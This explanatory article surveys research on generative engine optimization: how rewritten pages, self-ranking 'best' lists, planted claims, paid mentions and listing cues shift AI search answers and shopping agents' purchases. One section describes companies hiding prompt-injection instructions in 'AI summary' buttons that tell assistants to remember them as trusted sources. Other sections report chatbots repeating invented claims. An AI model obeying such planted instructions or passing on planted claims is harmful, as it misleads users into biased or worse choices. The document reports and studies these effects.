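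Kim and colleagues did better with instructions for each stage. Their method copies key names and numbers into the structural fields, puts the main claim at the start of the body, repeats the topic by name instead of using pronouns, and leaves fields that are already clear unchanged. It raised citations from 50% to 58%, although the rewritten pages also dropped in rank at the reranking stage. They designed the method after studying results from the same benchmark, so a new set of pages would be a stronger test.

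Shopping was the only one of the nine domains where every method reduced citations. Kim and colleagues suggest that product pages are already well organized, and that rewrites move them away from the casual tone of requests such as gift ideas for a friend. The rewrites also did worse when the query was reworded, and worst when the new wording was more general. This is a problem for sellers because live engines reword queries before searching.

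A page can rank well in retrieval but badly in the final answer, so a seller who compares versions of a page only by search position can choose the wrong one. Given the same instructions, the open model Llama 3.3 70B wrote keyword-heavy pages of about 296 words, while GPT-5-mini wrote pages of about 782. Among three models' versions, Llama's ranked highest in 42.2% of retrievals but in only 7.0% of final answers, often because it repeated the query's words without answering the question.

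### How much live engines vary

SAGEO Arena is a reproducible model of an engine, but it lacks the private ranking signals and user data of a commercial one. Audits of live engines cannot isolate the effect of a rewrite, but they show how much the factors in the formula vary. The first factor, whether the engine searches at all, depends largely on the question. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) is the source of the earlier figure that 57.8% of ChatGPT runs made no web search, which was inferred from the absence of citations. Many of the study's 32 prompts needed no search, such as one asking how a notebook differs from a laptop.

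*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compares Google's ordinary search with five generative engines on 4,706 queries. Search was optional for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and its median number of links was zero. It correctly answered 249 questions about capital cities without searching. It usually searched on trending topics, but when it did not, its answers could be badly out of date. For example, it described the boxer Ricky Hatton as alive after his death.

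On Google, the benefit of rewriting also depends on whether an AI Overview appears. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries in December 2025. They got an overview for 51.5% of a representative set of real searches and 94.6% of complex explanatory questions, but for only 17.4% of the product keywords that people type into Amazon. If headphone buyers mostly search Google with keywords, even the best-written page will seldom have an AI answer to appear in.

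The second factor can be zero for reasons unrelated to wording. Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers that Gemini never cited, although each appeared for at least 20 queries in both Google search and AI Overviews. All of them had blocked Google-Extended, the setting that lets a site keep its content out of Gemini's training and answers. They included WIRED and Consumer Reports, which both review products. When sites like these opt out, sellers' own pages may compete with less independent testing.

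Even for an eligible page, the result changes from one run to the next. Schulte and colleagues sent their prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode every day for about six weeks. They compared the cited sources using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of sources two answers share by the number of distinct sources across both. Two answers with ten sources each, five of them in common, score 5/15, or 0.33.

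The average overlap score from one day to the next was between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the product category. Schulte and colleagues describe a score of 0.35 as a turnover of about 65%, which makes the change sound larger than it is. For lists of equal length, that score means about half of one day's sources appear again the next day. Counting a day without citations as complete disagreement with a day that had some also lowers the average.

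Schulte and colleagues got similar scores, from 0.32 to 0.43, when they repeated a prompt within 24 hours, even after removing the runs without citations. So most of the variation probably comes from randomness in the engines, not changes on the web. ChatGPT was the least stable, at 0.23, and Gemini the most, at 0.51.

Google's overviews look steadier in the short run. In a sample of 100 queries, Grossman and colleagues found a Jaccard similarity of 0.66 between two simultaneous runs, compared with 0.78 for ordinary search results. Small edits to a query, such as adding a question mark or writing "what's" for "what is", changed the overviews' sources more than they changed the ordinary results. The difference grows over time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, 18% of the pages behind AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search.

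Different engines also use different sources. Across Grossman's queries, the sources used by ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and Gemini had average similarities of only 0.11 to 0.18, although Google runs all three. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites a companion study that found extremely little overlap between four live engines given the same prompt. A headphone maker whose page appears in an AI Overview therefore can't infer much about whether ChatGPT will use it.

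### What a seller of AI rankings can promise

AI answers have no single ranked list of pages like the one customers know from Google, so agencies that promise a high "ranking" cannot deliver one in that sense. They can measure how often a particular engine mentions a brand or cites a page, for a stated set of prompts over a stated period. Schulte and colleagues recommend running each prompt at least seven times a day to track brands and eight to track sources, and averaging the results over two to four weeks.

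Even seven runs give only weak evidence that an edit worked. With that many, the 95% margin of error for how often an engine mentioned a brand was still about 16 percentage points either way. The rewrite in the earlier example raised the chance of a citation from 20% to 28% once the page was in the context. Detecting that rise with 80% probability would take roughly 440 independent runs before the edit and 440 after it, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) finds that confidence intervals for citation share are commonly 5 to 7 percentage points wide for sites cited by OpenAI's SearchGPT, so an agency cannot credit a gain of that size to its own work without repeated sampling.

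Leaving out answers without citations can also inflate a reported citation rate. Suppose a dashboard does this and reports that ChatGPT cites a client in 30% of answers. If only 42% of answers have any citations, as in Schulte's runs, ChatGPT cites the client in about 13% of all answers. Martinez wants such reports to include the answers without citations and show each factor separately. A single quality score for a page can't replace these figures. *From Prompt to Recommendation* describes work by Bajemon and Rochet in which generic page scores were only weakly associated with the order of citations, while relevance to the particular query was much more informative.

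Grossman and colleagues conclude that optimizing for a high position in AI answers may be unreliable. Their evidence supports this for any single answer, but an edit can still raise a page's average position despite random variation. The variation makes the improvement hard to prove, and an agency can easily present a lucky week as a success. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), a study of 102 brands based on the GEO platform Ranqo, leaves for future work a randomized trial of how much visibility brands gain by following the platform's recommendations.

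### Whether citations bring visitors

A citation is worth little to most sellers unless somebody clicks on it or buys something, and the formula doesn't cover clicks or purchases. The most detailed evidence on traffic comes from Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*. They work for Glasp, a web-highlighting service whose site has hundreds of thousands of pages that answer questions about YouTube videos. In January 2026, Glasp began changing those pages and left the rest of its site alone.

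Visits from ChatGPT to the changed pages grew 6.1-fold between January and May. Visits to the untouched pages grew 3.5-fold over the same months because ChatGPT was sending more people to the web. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves an increase of about 1.75-fold that this wider growth doesn't explain. Comparing the lowest day with the highest would have been the most misleading measure, giving a 38-fold rise.

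Even the smaller figure needs correcting, because the YouTube pages had been gaining on the rest of the site before January. Watanabe and Nakayashiki therefore fitted a trend to the weekly ratio between the two groups and estimated that the ratio jumped by a factor of 1.82 when the changes began (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.54).

Watanabe and Nakayashiki then ran a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for earlier dates when nothing had happened. If similar jumps appear at those dates, the January jump may also be a coincidence. The p-value was 0.16, meaning that about one false date in six produced a jump at least as large as January's, and the largest was slightly bigger. The ratio had also more than doubled between July and October 2025 without any intervention, so they reasonably call their result suggestive.

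Glasp's test also combined rewriting with other changes. Besides turning titles into questions and opening pages with short answers, the company merged duplicate addresses, removed pages that attracted no interest, and created pages at addresses that AI crawlers had requested but not found. These new pages could have brought in visitors even if the rewriting did nothing. The changes do not seem to have hurt ordinary search traffic much. Google clicks to the changed pages fell by about 25%, compared with about 20% across the site, and Glasp had deliberately left its most-clicked pages alone.

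In a Pinterest study, Zhang and colleagues report that a large deployment of AI agents for GEO brought 20% more traffic than a control group received. Such evidence from a working product is rare. But Martinez, who reviews the study, finds too little detail about the size of the groups, how the company assigned them, the statistical uncertainty and what the system changed, so the 20% is a poor guide to what another site could expect.

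Martinez's review, which covers work up to 14 July 2026, found no technique with a stable effect across several engines on whether they discover a page or whether people click through to it. As a next experiment, Watanabe and Nakayashiki propose rewriting some of the eligible pages and leaving a random selection of the others unchanged. With enough pages in each group, both would be equally exposed to ChatGPT's growth and to any earlier trend. A site as large as Glasp's has more than enough pages for this, but a headphone maker with a dozen products would have to rely on trials run by others.

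## What companies publish for chatbots to find

Many companies have started publishing for chatbots without waiting for such trials. Some publish self-published rankings, which are "best products" lists that put the company's own product at the top. Shopify, which sells software for running online shops, has at least 60 on its blog, with titles such as "10 Best Ecommerce Platforms for Small Business in 2026". Shopify always comes first, while the rivals below it change from list to list. Will Oremus counted these lists in June 2026 for The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized*, and also found nearly 300 from ClickUp, which makes project-management software, and at least six from the design platform Figma.

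Shopify declined to comment and ClickUp did not respond. A Figma spokesperson called the lists "one way we help people understand what Figma does" and how it compares with other tools. Someone who reads such a list on Figma's site can see that it is Figma's opinion, but Oremus argues that the lists are probably not meant for people. When he asked ChatGPT for the "best way to set up an online storefront", it named Shopify first and cited Shopify's own rankings among its sources.

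This doesn't prove that the lists caused the recommendation. Shopify is famous enough that ChatGPT might have named it without searching, and a citation doesn't show what the answer would have been without the cited page. Shopify could find out by taking the lists down and asking ChatGPT the question many more times, but it has little reason to.

The practice extends well beyond these three companies. For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the search consultant Lily Ray had Claude search her data on Google's AI Overviews for "best software" pages on which a vendor ranked itself. Claude found 184 pages from 146 brands. Ahrefs' *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (2025) examined 26,283 web addresses that ChatGPT cited. "Best" lists were the most common type, according to Makosiewicz's later Ahrefs article, *Self-Promotional Content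 Works*. However, Ahrefs sells SEO software. The prompts also asked for recommendations, so it is not surprising that ChatGPT cited lists of them.

In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain recalled a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best" questions cited a list in which a company ranked itself first. He did not name the study, but if he meant the one by Ahrefs, the 44% probably covers all "best" lists, including those by independent reviewers.

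### Why a company's own list gets through

Suppose the headphone maker publishes a page called "Best over-ear headphones under $150 (2026)". If an engine turns a shopper's request into a search for the best over-ear headphones under $150, the page's title will match the search almost word for word. The maker's product page is a poorer match, since the maker has no reason to mention a price limit or compare several models there. The list also gives the engine a finished comparison that ranks the models and explains each ranking.

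For some questions, a chatbot may find little besides what companies publish. Search specialists use the term "data void" for a question that few reliable pages answer. A magazine might publish one guide to e-commerce platforms, but Shopify has separate lists for small businesses and for cheap platforms, and it can keep dividing the subject for as long as buyers ask narrower questions. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* links data voids to the way people now search. Google has said that about 15% of searches in 2025 were new to it, and detailed requests to a chatbot are more likely to be ones with few sources to check a claim against. A new search is not necessarily a data void, though, because "best headphones for a noisy bus to Leeds" may be new to Google and still match hundreds of ordinary reviews.

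A company can also keep its list looking new. BGR reports that nearly 80% of the more than 1,000 blog posts cited in the Ahrefs study had been updated that year, and concludes that recency mattered most. The figure cannot support that conclusion without a comparison with posts that ChatGPT did not cite, which may have been just as recent. The controlled comparison described earlier, in which models preferred the version of a review dated 2026, is better evidence.

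But the tactic has a drawback, which the title of Ray's article refers to. A maker that ranks itself above nine rivals also gives the engine information about those rivals, which the engine can still use if it discounts the maker's opinion of itself. Ahrefs, whose research helped draw attention to these lists, has since published an experiment titled "Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires".

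### The hot-dog test

Germain wanted to see how easily he could plant a claim. After a tip from Ray in early 2026, he wrote a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He based the ranking on a nonexistent championship in South Dakota and put himself first. Gizmodo reported that he credited himself with eating 7.5 hot dogs. The other contestants were either invented reporters or real ones who had given him permission.

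Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, according to Futurism. Unlike the Shopify case, this test shows cause and effect. Germain invented the championship, so the engines must have taken the claim from his page or from something that repeated it.

It worked under unusually easy conditions, though. According to Gizmodo, Google's data showed no search interest in the subject, so a single page could dominate it. Germain repeated the trick with a page about traffic officers who are good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, the AI Overview described two officers Germain had made up. Neither test shows that one blog post could push a new pair of headphones past established brands with thousands of reviews. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions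 a success in a crowded market, where a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. That single case doesn't show how often such attempts would fail.

Competition mattered even in the hot dog example. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself in first place, but the chatbot she was trying to influence still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages now backed up his claim, including several blog posts and his own BBC article. If he is right, the chatbot treated the BBC article as support even though he wrote there that the claim was false.

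Germain also found serious cases. Answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online, and some financial advice came from sponsored content. The BBC's examples, according to BGR, also include cannabis gummies, hair transplant clinics and firms that sell gold for retirement accounts. A person who opened the original page might notice who wrote it, but the chatbot's answer can leave that out. A buyer may then mistake a company's ranking for neutral advice, even if the company's site discloses who wrote it.

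### Agencies that sell mentions

Smaller companies can pay someone else to do this. In a January 2026 column for The Wall Street Journal, republished by Mint, Christopher Mims described First Page Sage, a former SEO firm run by Evan Bailyn. Its clients include little-known makers of industrial fittings and hot tubs. The firm writes a "brand authority statement" for each client and places it on at least ten websites, most of which belong to other clients. Associating a company with the phrase "highest-rated for sciatica" on several of these sites can be enough to make it ChatGPT's first answer to "What's the best hot tub for sciatica?"

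By the tests set out earlier, the phrase is dishonest unless someone has rated hot tubs for sciatica. It also fails the test on disclosed interests if the blogs don't disclose the arrangement, because ten sites seem to agree independently when one agency wrote for all of them.

Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Mims that a model with a lot of information about a subject is hard to sway, much like a human expert, while one with little is easier. Bailyn's choice of clients fits this explanation. Bailyn offers his own firm as proof of his skill, since chatbots name him or his company when asked for the leading authorities on GEO. That proof is weaker than it sounds because GEO is a new subject and the firms that sell it write much of what there is to find about it.

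Bailyn's traffic figures also call for caution, because his clients have paid to be visible to AI. He says that AI now accounts for 44% of their referrals (visits sent by other sites and apps), and that a year earlier 90% came from Google. Across 6,500 independent publishers in the advertising network Raptive, links from ChatGPT bring less than 0.5% of traffic, according to The Atlantic. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Raptive's is a share of all traffic and Bailyn's is a share of referrals only. Publishers and sellers also want different things from a chatbot's answer, because a recipe site earns nothing from a reader who doesn't visit, whereas Shopify can gain a customer who never opens its list.

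Other firms sell measurements of how models describe brands. Semafor's *How AI is rewriting the SEO script* (2026) describes a start-up that says it runs thousands of prompts a day to do this for its clients. The results can be hard to interpret even when nobody disputes the counts. Semafor's *AI is the latest gatekeeper between brands and buyers* (2026) says that BrightEdge, an SEO company, reported that Google's AI Overviews were 44% more likely than ChatGPT to be negative about a brand. Google told Fortune (2026) that the method was flawed and the difference was a negligible 1%.

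Both figures could be right. If Google meant one percentage point, negative answers might make up 3.3% of AI Overviews and 2.3% of ChatGPT's answers. The rate for AI Overviews would then be about 44% higher, though more than 96% of answers on each service would not be negative. BrightEdge and Google have reasons to quote the larger and smaller figures, respectively. Semafor also reports that some companies are producing a lot of positive content about themselves to improve their standing in AI answers.

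### Why campaigns spread to other sites

A company's own pages may not be enough, because AI search engines also depend heavily on what others write about it. Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the sources these engines used with those in Google's ordinary results and found that the AI engines relied more on third-party coverage, such as reviews and news articles, and less on brands' own sites. Mims says a review in an independent newspaper has more influence than a comment on Reddit, although comments help too.

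Chen's study is observational, so it shows where engines get their material but not what a company would gain by adding to it. A good pair of headphones attracts both reviews and recommendations because it is good, so a paid mention of a mediocre pair might not have the same effect. An average across many questions is also a poor guide to narrow ones, since engines can prefer independent reviews in general and still cite Shopify's list where no independent review exists.

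Ahrefs ran a more direct test with an invented brand, Xarumei. It published an official FAQ on the brand's site and false stories about the brand on other sites. PPC Land reports that almost all of the eight AI systems tested used the false stories, even though the FAQ explicitly denied them. Makosiewicz, who ran the test, concluded that AI systems favor the most detailed story, even if it's false.

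Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal objected that the test's design could not compare truth with lies. Every statement about an imaginary company is invented, including the official ones, and the company has no customers, history or earlier press coverage that an engine could check them against. The test does suggest that a new company can't count on a denial on its own site to correct what others publish, but it is much weaker evidence about established brands.

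Reddit may be the most important outside site for headphones. Mint's *AI is rewriting the old rules of Google Search and SEO* reports that, according to the software company Semrush, Reddit is ChatGPT's main source on consumer electronics, followed by the review site Tom's Guide and then Wikipedia. In traditional SEO, one link from an authoritative site could be worth more than hundreds of mentions elsewhere. Experts quoted in the article say AI systems favour large numbers of reviews and comments, and Semrush's marketing chief says more activity around a brand makes it more likely to come up. Semrush sells tools for tracking this, so it benefits if companies believe the claim.

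Moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum say that companies selling peptides and hormone therapy have been covertly posting there so that chatbots will pick up the posts, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Members can make such posts less prominent to people by voting them down, but the text stays on the page. Crawlers still read it if it seems to answer a specific question, according to L'ADN's *Les marques manipulent ChatGPT pour apparaître dans vos résultats*. It is unknown how often chatbots use these posts in their answers.

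Third-party coverage can also defeat a campaign. One of Bailyn's clients wanted ChatGPT to stop saying the company was based in China. Major news organizations had already reported the company's origins, and Bailyn told Mims, "We can't fight against that."

### What OpenAI and Google say

OpenAI and Google both told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. OpenAI told Mims that ChatGPT draws on its own search index, outside search services and licensed data, and that the company takes steps to detect and disrupt sources that have low credibility or may be part of covert influence campaigns. Google said its AI search features rely on ranking systems it has refined for years against tactics such as keyword stuffing. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers,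 a change the company calls a clarification of existing rules.

Defences against keyword stuffing would not necessarily stop a readable list on the site of a large, legitimate company. BGR reports that Google also told the BBC that AI Overviews were "99% spam-free". Even if accurate, that figure is an average, and most searches are about things nobody is trying to distort. The spam rate could be much higher for "best hot tub for sciatica" without noticeably changing the average. The figure also depends on whether Google counts a self-published ranking as spam.

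### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies have gone further and tried to change what a user's assistant remembers. Many assistants can store facts and preferences to use in later conversations. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reported that businesses had hidden instructions behind buttons offering an AI summary of a page. Clicking one also sent the assistant a request to treat the company as a trusted source in future. Over 60 days, the researchers found at least 50 different attempts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

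This is prompt injection, because the hidden text gives the assistant a command. All the companies involved were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website were already available and were marketed as a way to grow in AI search.

Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. The count comes only from links in email traffic, so it would miss buttons that users came across on websites. A successful attempt affects only people who used the link, but it may influence the recommendations they get weeks later, when they have forgotten the page. If they think to check, they can find the entry in the assistant's saved memories and delete it.

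## How listing text and placement change what a shopping agent buys

A shopping agent that has found eight pairs of headphones under $150 still has to choose one. The seller's wording, the price, the ratings and the order in which the shop lists the products can all affect that choice. Researchers can separate these influences by building a mock shop, changing one thing at a time and recording what the agent puts in the cart.

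### Position, badges and price in a mock shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES. Each page shows eight products from one category in two rows of four. The products are based on Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to buy whatever would suit a typical person. For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page by shuffling the products, varying the prices, ratings and review counts, and attaching three labels at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a low-stock warning.

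They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice. It gives each product *j* a score *U*, made up of the effects of its position, labels, price and reviews, and converts the scores into chances of a purchase:

$$\Pr(\text{buy } j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being bought by 2.9. An agent that would buy the product 10% of the time without the label buys it 24.3% of the time with it. The table applies the same calculation to other changes. Allouah and colleagues give the results for the two labels and the rating, and the other rows follow from their published estimates.

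| Change to a product with a 10% chance of purchase | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains the "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gains 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Doubles its number of reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Cuts its price by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Gains the "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

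All three models preferred products with lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews. An extra tenth of a star influenced their choices more than a 10% discount. The low-stock warning had no clear effect on two of the models and made Gemini less likely to buy the product.

The best position differed by model. If the eight products were identical and position did not matter, each would sell 12.5% of the time. By the paper's estimates, GPT-4.1 would buy the one in the top left corner 37% of the time. Claude would most often buy the second product in the top row (27%), and Gemini the third (20%). A shop therefore has no single best slot to sell to advertisers. The preference can also change abruptly when a model is updated. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top.

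Advertising to agents can still work despite the penalty for the "Sponsored" label. Allouah and colleagues assigned labels and positions separately, whereas a real advertiser usually gets both. With GPT-4.1, the label alone lowers a 10% chance of purchase to 8.0%, but the label combined with a move to the top row raises it to about 20%.

The position effects persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a ranked list of product data, similar to a merchant's feed, so they did not come from how the models read images. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, but telling it to put price first made it more sensitive to price and weakened the effect of "Overall Pick".

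ACES has no human shoppers for comparison, but *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compares 7,000 sessions from five models with field data on people. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a listing by less. The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a pattern Wadi and Ma did not find in people.

### What one rewritten description can gain

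Allouah and colleagues also tested how much a seller could gain from wording alone. They first ran each of the 24 combinations of buying model and product category 200 times, changing only the products' positions. They then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. A second model received that product's features, a screenshot of the shop and every rival's market share, and rewrote the product's description to appeal to the buying agent. The researchers told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the 200 trials with the new description.

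A product with a rewritten listing gained an average of 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But the change was not statistically significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and model. In the other six, the product gained between 9.0 and 23.6 points, and the largest gain was for a phone cover with Gemini. Claude's average gain came entirely from toilet paper and a phone cover. If the average weights every category equally, the other six products lost an average of about half a point with Claude.

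Some of the 75% may have had small real gains. With 200 trials before and 200 after, a product with a 20% share would need to gain roughly 8 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. A seller with thousands of sales a day would care about much smaller gains. On the other hand, the rewriting model had every rival's market share, which few sellers have, and the rivals in this test didn't change their own descriptions.

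### The price of a best-seller claim

Most experiments of this kind report how often an agent chooses a product. Cherep and colleagues used this measure in ABxLab, a test that varied prices, ratings, order and wording, and found large, predictable shifts in choice. But if two sales claims each get the product chosen every time, the choice rate cannot show which claim is stronger.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, get around the ceiling by raising the price. They start with two matched products and add a cue to one of them. A cue is a piece of seller-written text, such as a best-seller claim or an endorsement, that may change an agent's choice. They then make the product with the cue more expensive until the agent picks it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the cue's price-equivalent:

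$$\mathrm{PE} = \inf\{\, g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \,\}$$

Here *g* is the premium as a share of the base price, and *S*(*g*) is the fraction of the time the agent picks the product with the cue at that premium. The price-equivalent is the smallest premium at which *S*(*g*) falls to one half.

The researchers used six pairs of products in each of two categories, headphones and coffee machines. The two products in a pair had the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. The researchers tested eight premiums from 0% to 26%, with 24 trials for each pair at each premium. Each product carried the cue in half of those trials, and the product with the cue came first in half. Testing one cue in one category therefore took 1,152 trials, and the whole audit of seven models took 113,472.

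Balancing the order of products matters because of order bias, a model's tendency to favour an option because of its position in a list. GPT-4o, the main model in the audit, picked the first product in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% when the cue had little effect. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first product about 97% of the time. When each product is listed first equally often, Llama therefore picks each one close to 50% of the time, which looks like indifference.

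Suppose two identical pairs of headphones cost $100, and one maker adds "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with this sentence every time. On average across the six product pairs, it picked that product more than half the time at a 12% premium, but less than half the time at 18%. A straight line between those two results puts the break-even point at 12.9%, so the maker could charge $112.90 and still be chosen half the time over the identical $100 pair.

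The table shows what other sentences were worth to GPT-4o, in dollars on a $100 product.

| Text added to the listing | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | $21.40 | $21.40 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | $12.90 | $15.00 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | $1.30 | $1.80 |
| "A popular choice." | $0.70 | $1.10 |
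| A recommendation from experts on that kind of product | $19.80 | $21.60 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | $1.60 | $1.50 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | $22.30 | over $26 |
| A neutral sentence | $2.00 | $1.50 |

In the headphone tests, six cue conditions won at least 95% of choices at equal price, but the price increase they could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The choice rate can even rank a weaker cue above a stronger one. The stock warning won 95% of choices at equal price but lost its advantage once the product cost $1.60 more, so it seems to have worked mainly as a tiebreaker. The sentence about buyers keeping the product won only 72% of choices at equal price but could offset a price increase of $22.30.

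These amounts are imprecise. The estimate of 12.9% has a 95% confidence interval of 10.9% to 17.1%, and the results for individual pairs of headphones ranged from 10% to more than 26%. They also vary with wording. In a test on one pair, twelve truthful rewrites of a description, all with the same facts and cues, had price-equivalents from 2.3% to 8.0%. Buecheler and colleagues trust the ranking of cues more than the exact percentages.

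The text models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, are also not the newest, and their responses differed widely. The claim of 10,000 customers was equivalent to a price change of 12.9% for GPT-4o, 13.4% for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet chose the product with the stock warning only 19% of the time. Comparing price-equivalents across models can mislead, because they depend on how strongly a model responds to price as well as to the cue. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller at more than twice the price of an otherwise identical product. But it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%, so price barely affected its choices.

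For the same reason, the dollar amounts would not carry over to a real shop. Price is an easy way to choose between two otherwise identical products, and without a cue, GPT-4o almost never picked one that cost 10% more than the other. Products in ACES differed in many ways, so price mattered less, and the "Overall Pick" label could offset a price increase of 65% to 138%, depending on the model. An agent also has more reason to trust that label, which comes from the shop, than a seller's praise of its own product.

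A listing's format can matter as much as its wording. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The claim of 10,000 customers was worth 2.0% to Jev when it read the listings as ordinary text and 10.8% as structured data.

### When following a cue is a mistake

An agent that follows a best-seller claim may be making a good choice. Suppose a buyer would pay $150 for headphones that last and nothing for a faulty pair. If 12% of ordinary pairs fail but only 4% of best-sellers do, a true best-seller claim is worth 8% of $150, or $12. GPT-4o's $12.90 would then be about right. If half the sellers who make the claim are lying, and their headphones fail as often as ordinary ones, the claim is worth only $6, and the agent overpays.

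The experiment cannot show which case applies. Buecheler and colleagues treated every cue as true, and the agents had no way to check. The agents did have a small reason for doubt, because the supposed best-seller had no more ratings than its twin.

The audit separates cues that carry information from those that only change the wording. A customer count, an expert's recommendation and a stock warning all give the agent new information, so their price-equivalents combine the value of that information with the effect of the seller's phrasing. GPT-4o gave some weight to whether the experts' field was relevant. "Recommended by audio experts" had a price-equivalent of only 1.9% on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6% for a recommendation from experts in the right field.

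The two sentences in the framing test state the same fact, because if nine out of ten buyers keep a product, one in ten returns it. An agent that pays $22 more because of the sentence about keeping the product gets nothing extra for the money. This is the clearest error in the audit, but not every change of wording affected GPT-4o. It showed no preference between a percentage and the equivalent fraction, or between two scales for the same rating. The sentence about keeping the product did not affect Llama 3.3 70B's choices.

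The ACES results need the same care, because in a real shop the first result may come first because it suits the request, and an "Overall Pick" may have earned its label. Allouah and colleagues assigned both at random, so neither was evidence of a better product, but the agents could not know that. Favouring the top row was clearly wrong only when the instructions told them to ignore position. The agents also made clear errors in comparing ratings. When one of several otherwise identical products was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one 28.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 15.1% of the time.

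Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, tested 600 recommendation cases in which the target product was flawed. They used 22 GEO methods to rewrite the sources that the seller controlled so that the product looked better supported than it was, then checked whether the agent's recommendations were still useful to the user. The rewrites made flawed products appear among the recommendations up to 83.2 percentage points more often.

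That figure is the largest effect, so it doesn't show how much a typical rewrite matters. Wen and colleagues also tested only sources that had already reached the agent, so the figure doesn't account for any that the agent would have failed to retrieve. But unlike a preference for best-sellers, this result can't be explained as a reasonable choice, because the product was worse for the user however persuasive its sources were.

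### Shops that favour the wrong product

A marketplace can steer an agent without any help from the seller. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces, including a general retailer, a food delivery service and a site for short-term rentals. Each of the 52 standard tasks asks for a product that meets certain limits and is best on one or more measures, such as the cheapest laptop under $1,000. Exactly one product in the catalogue satisfies each request, so the researchers can tell whether the agent bought the right one.

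Every task has two versions with the same products, facts and prices. The neutral version has no steering, and the other combines eight common commercial practices: sponsored placement, rankings that favour certain products, fees that appear late, promotional discounts, preselected extras, urgency and popularity claims, trust badges, and obstacles to changing a choice. These practices favour a random set of products that never includes the right one. Li and colleagues falsified no fact relevant to the decision, and an agent could always find the true price before paying.

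Across five model families, agents bought the right product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the steered ones. The best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. The steering always worked against the user, but a real shop's favoured product will sometimes be the best choice. These figures therefore show how badly agents can do in a hostile shop, not how often they fail in ordinary ones.

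Li and colleagues also tested each practice separately with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 20 tasks in the general retail shop. Where the shop placed a product affected this model's choices much more than the sales language around it. Without steering, the agent bought the right product every time. Sponsored placement alone reduced its success rate to 63.3%, biased ranking to 75.0% and late fees to 83.3%. Each of the other five practices, including urgency claims and trust badges, lowered the rate by no more than 10 percentage points. All eight together reduced it to 51.7%.

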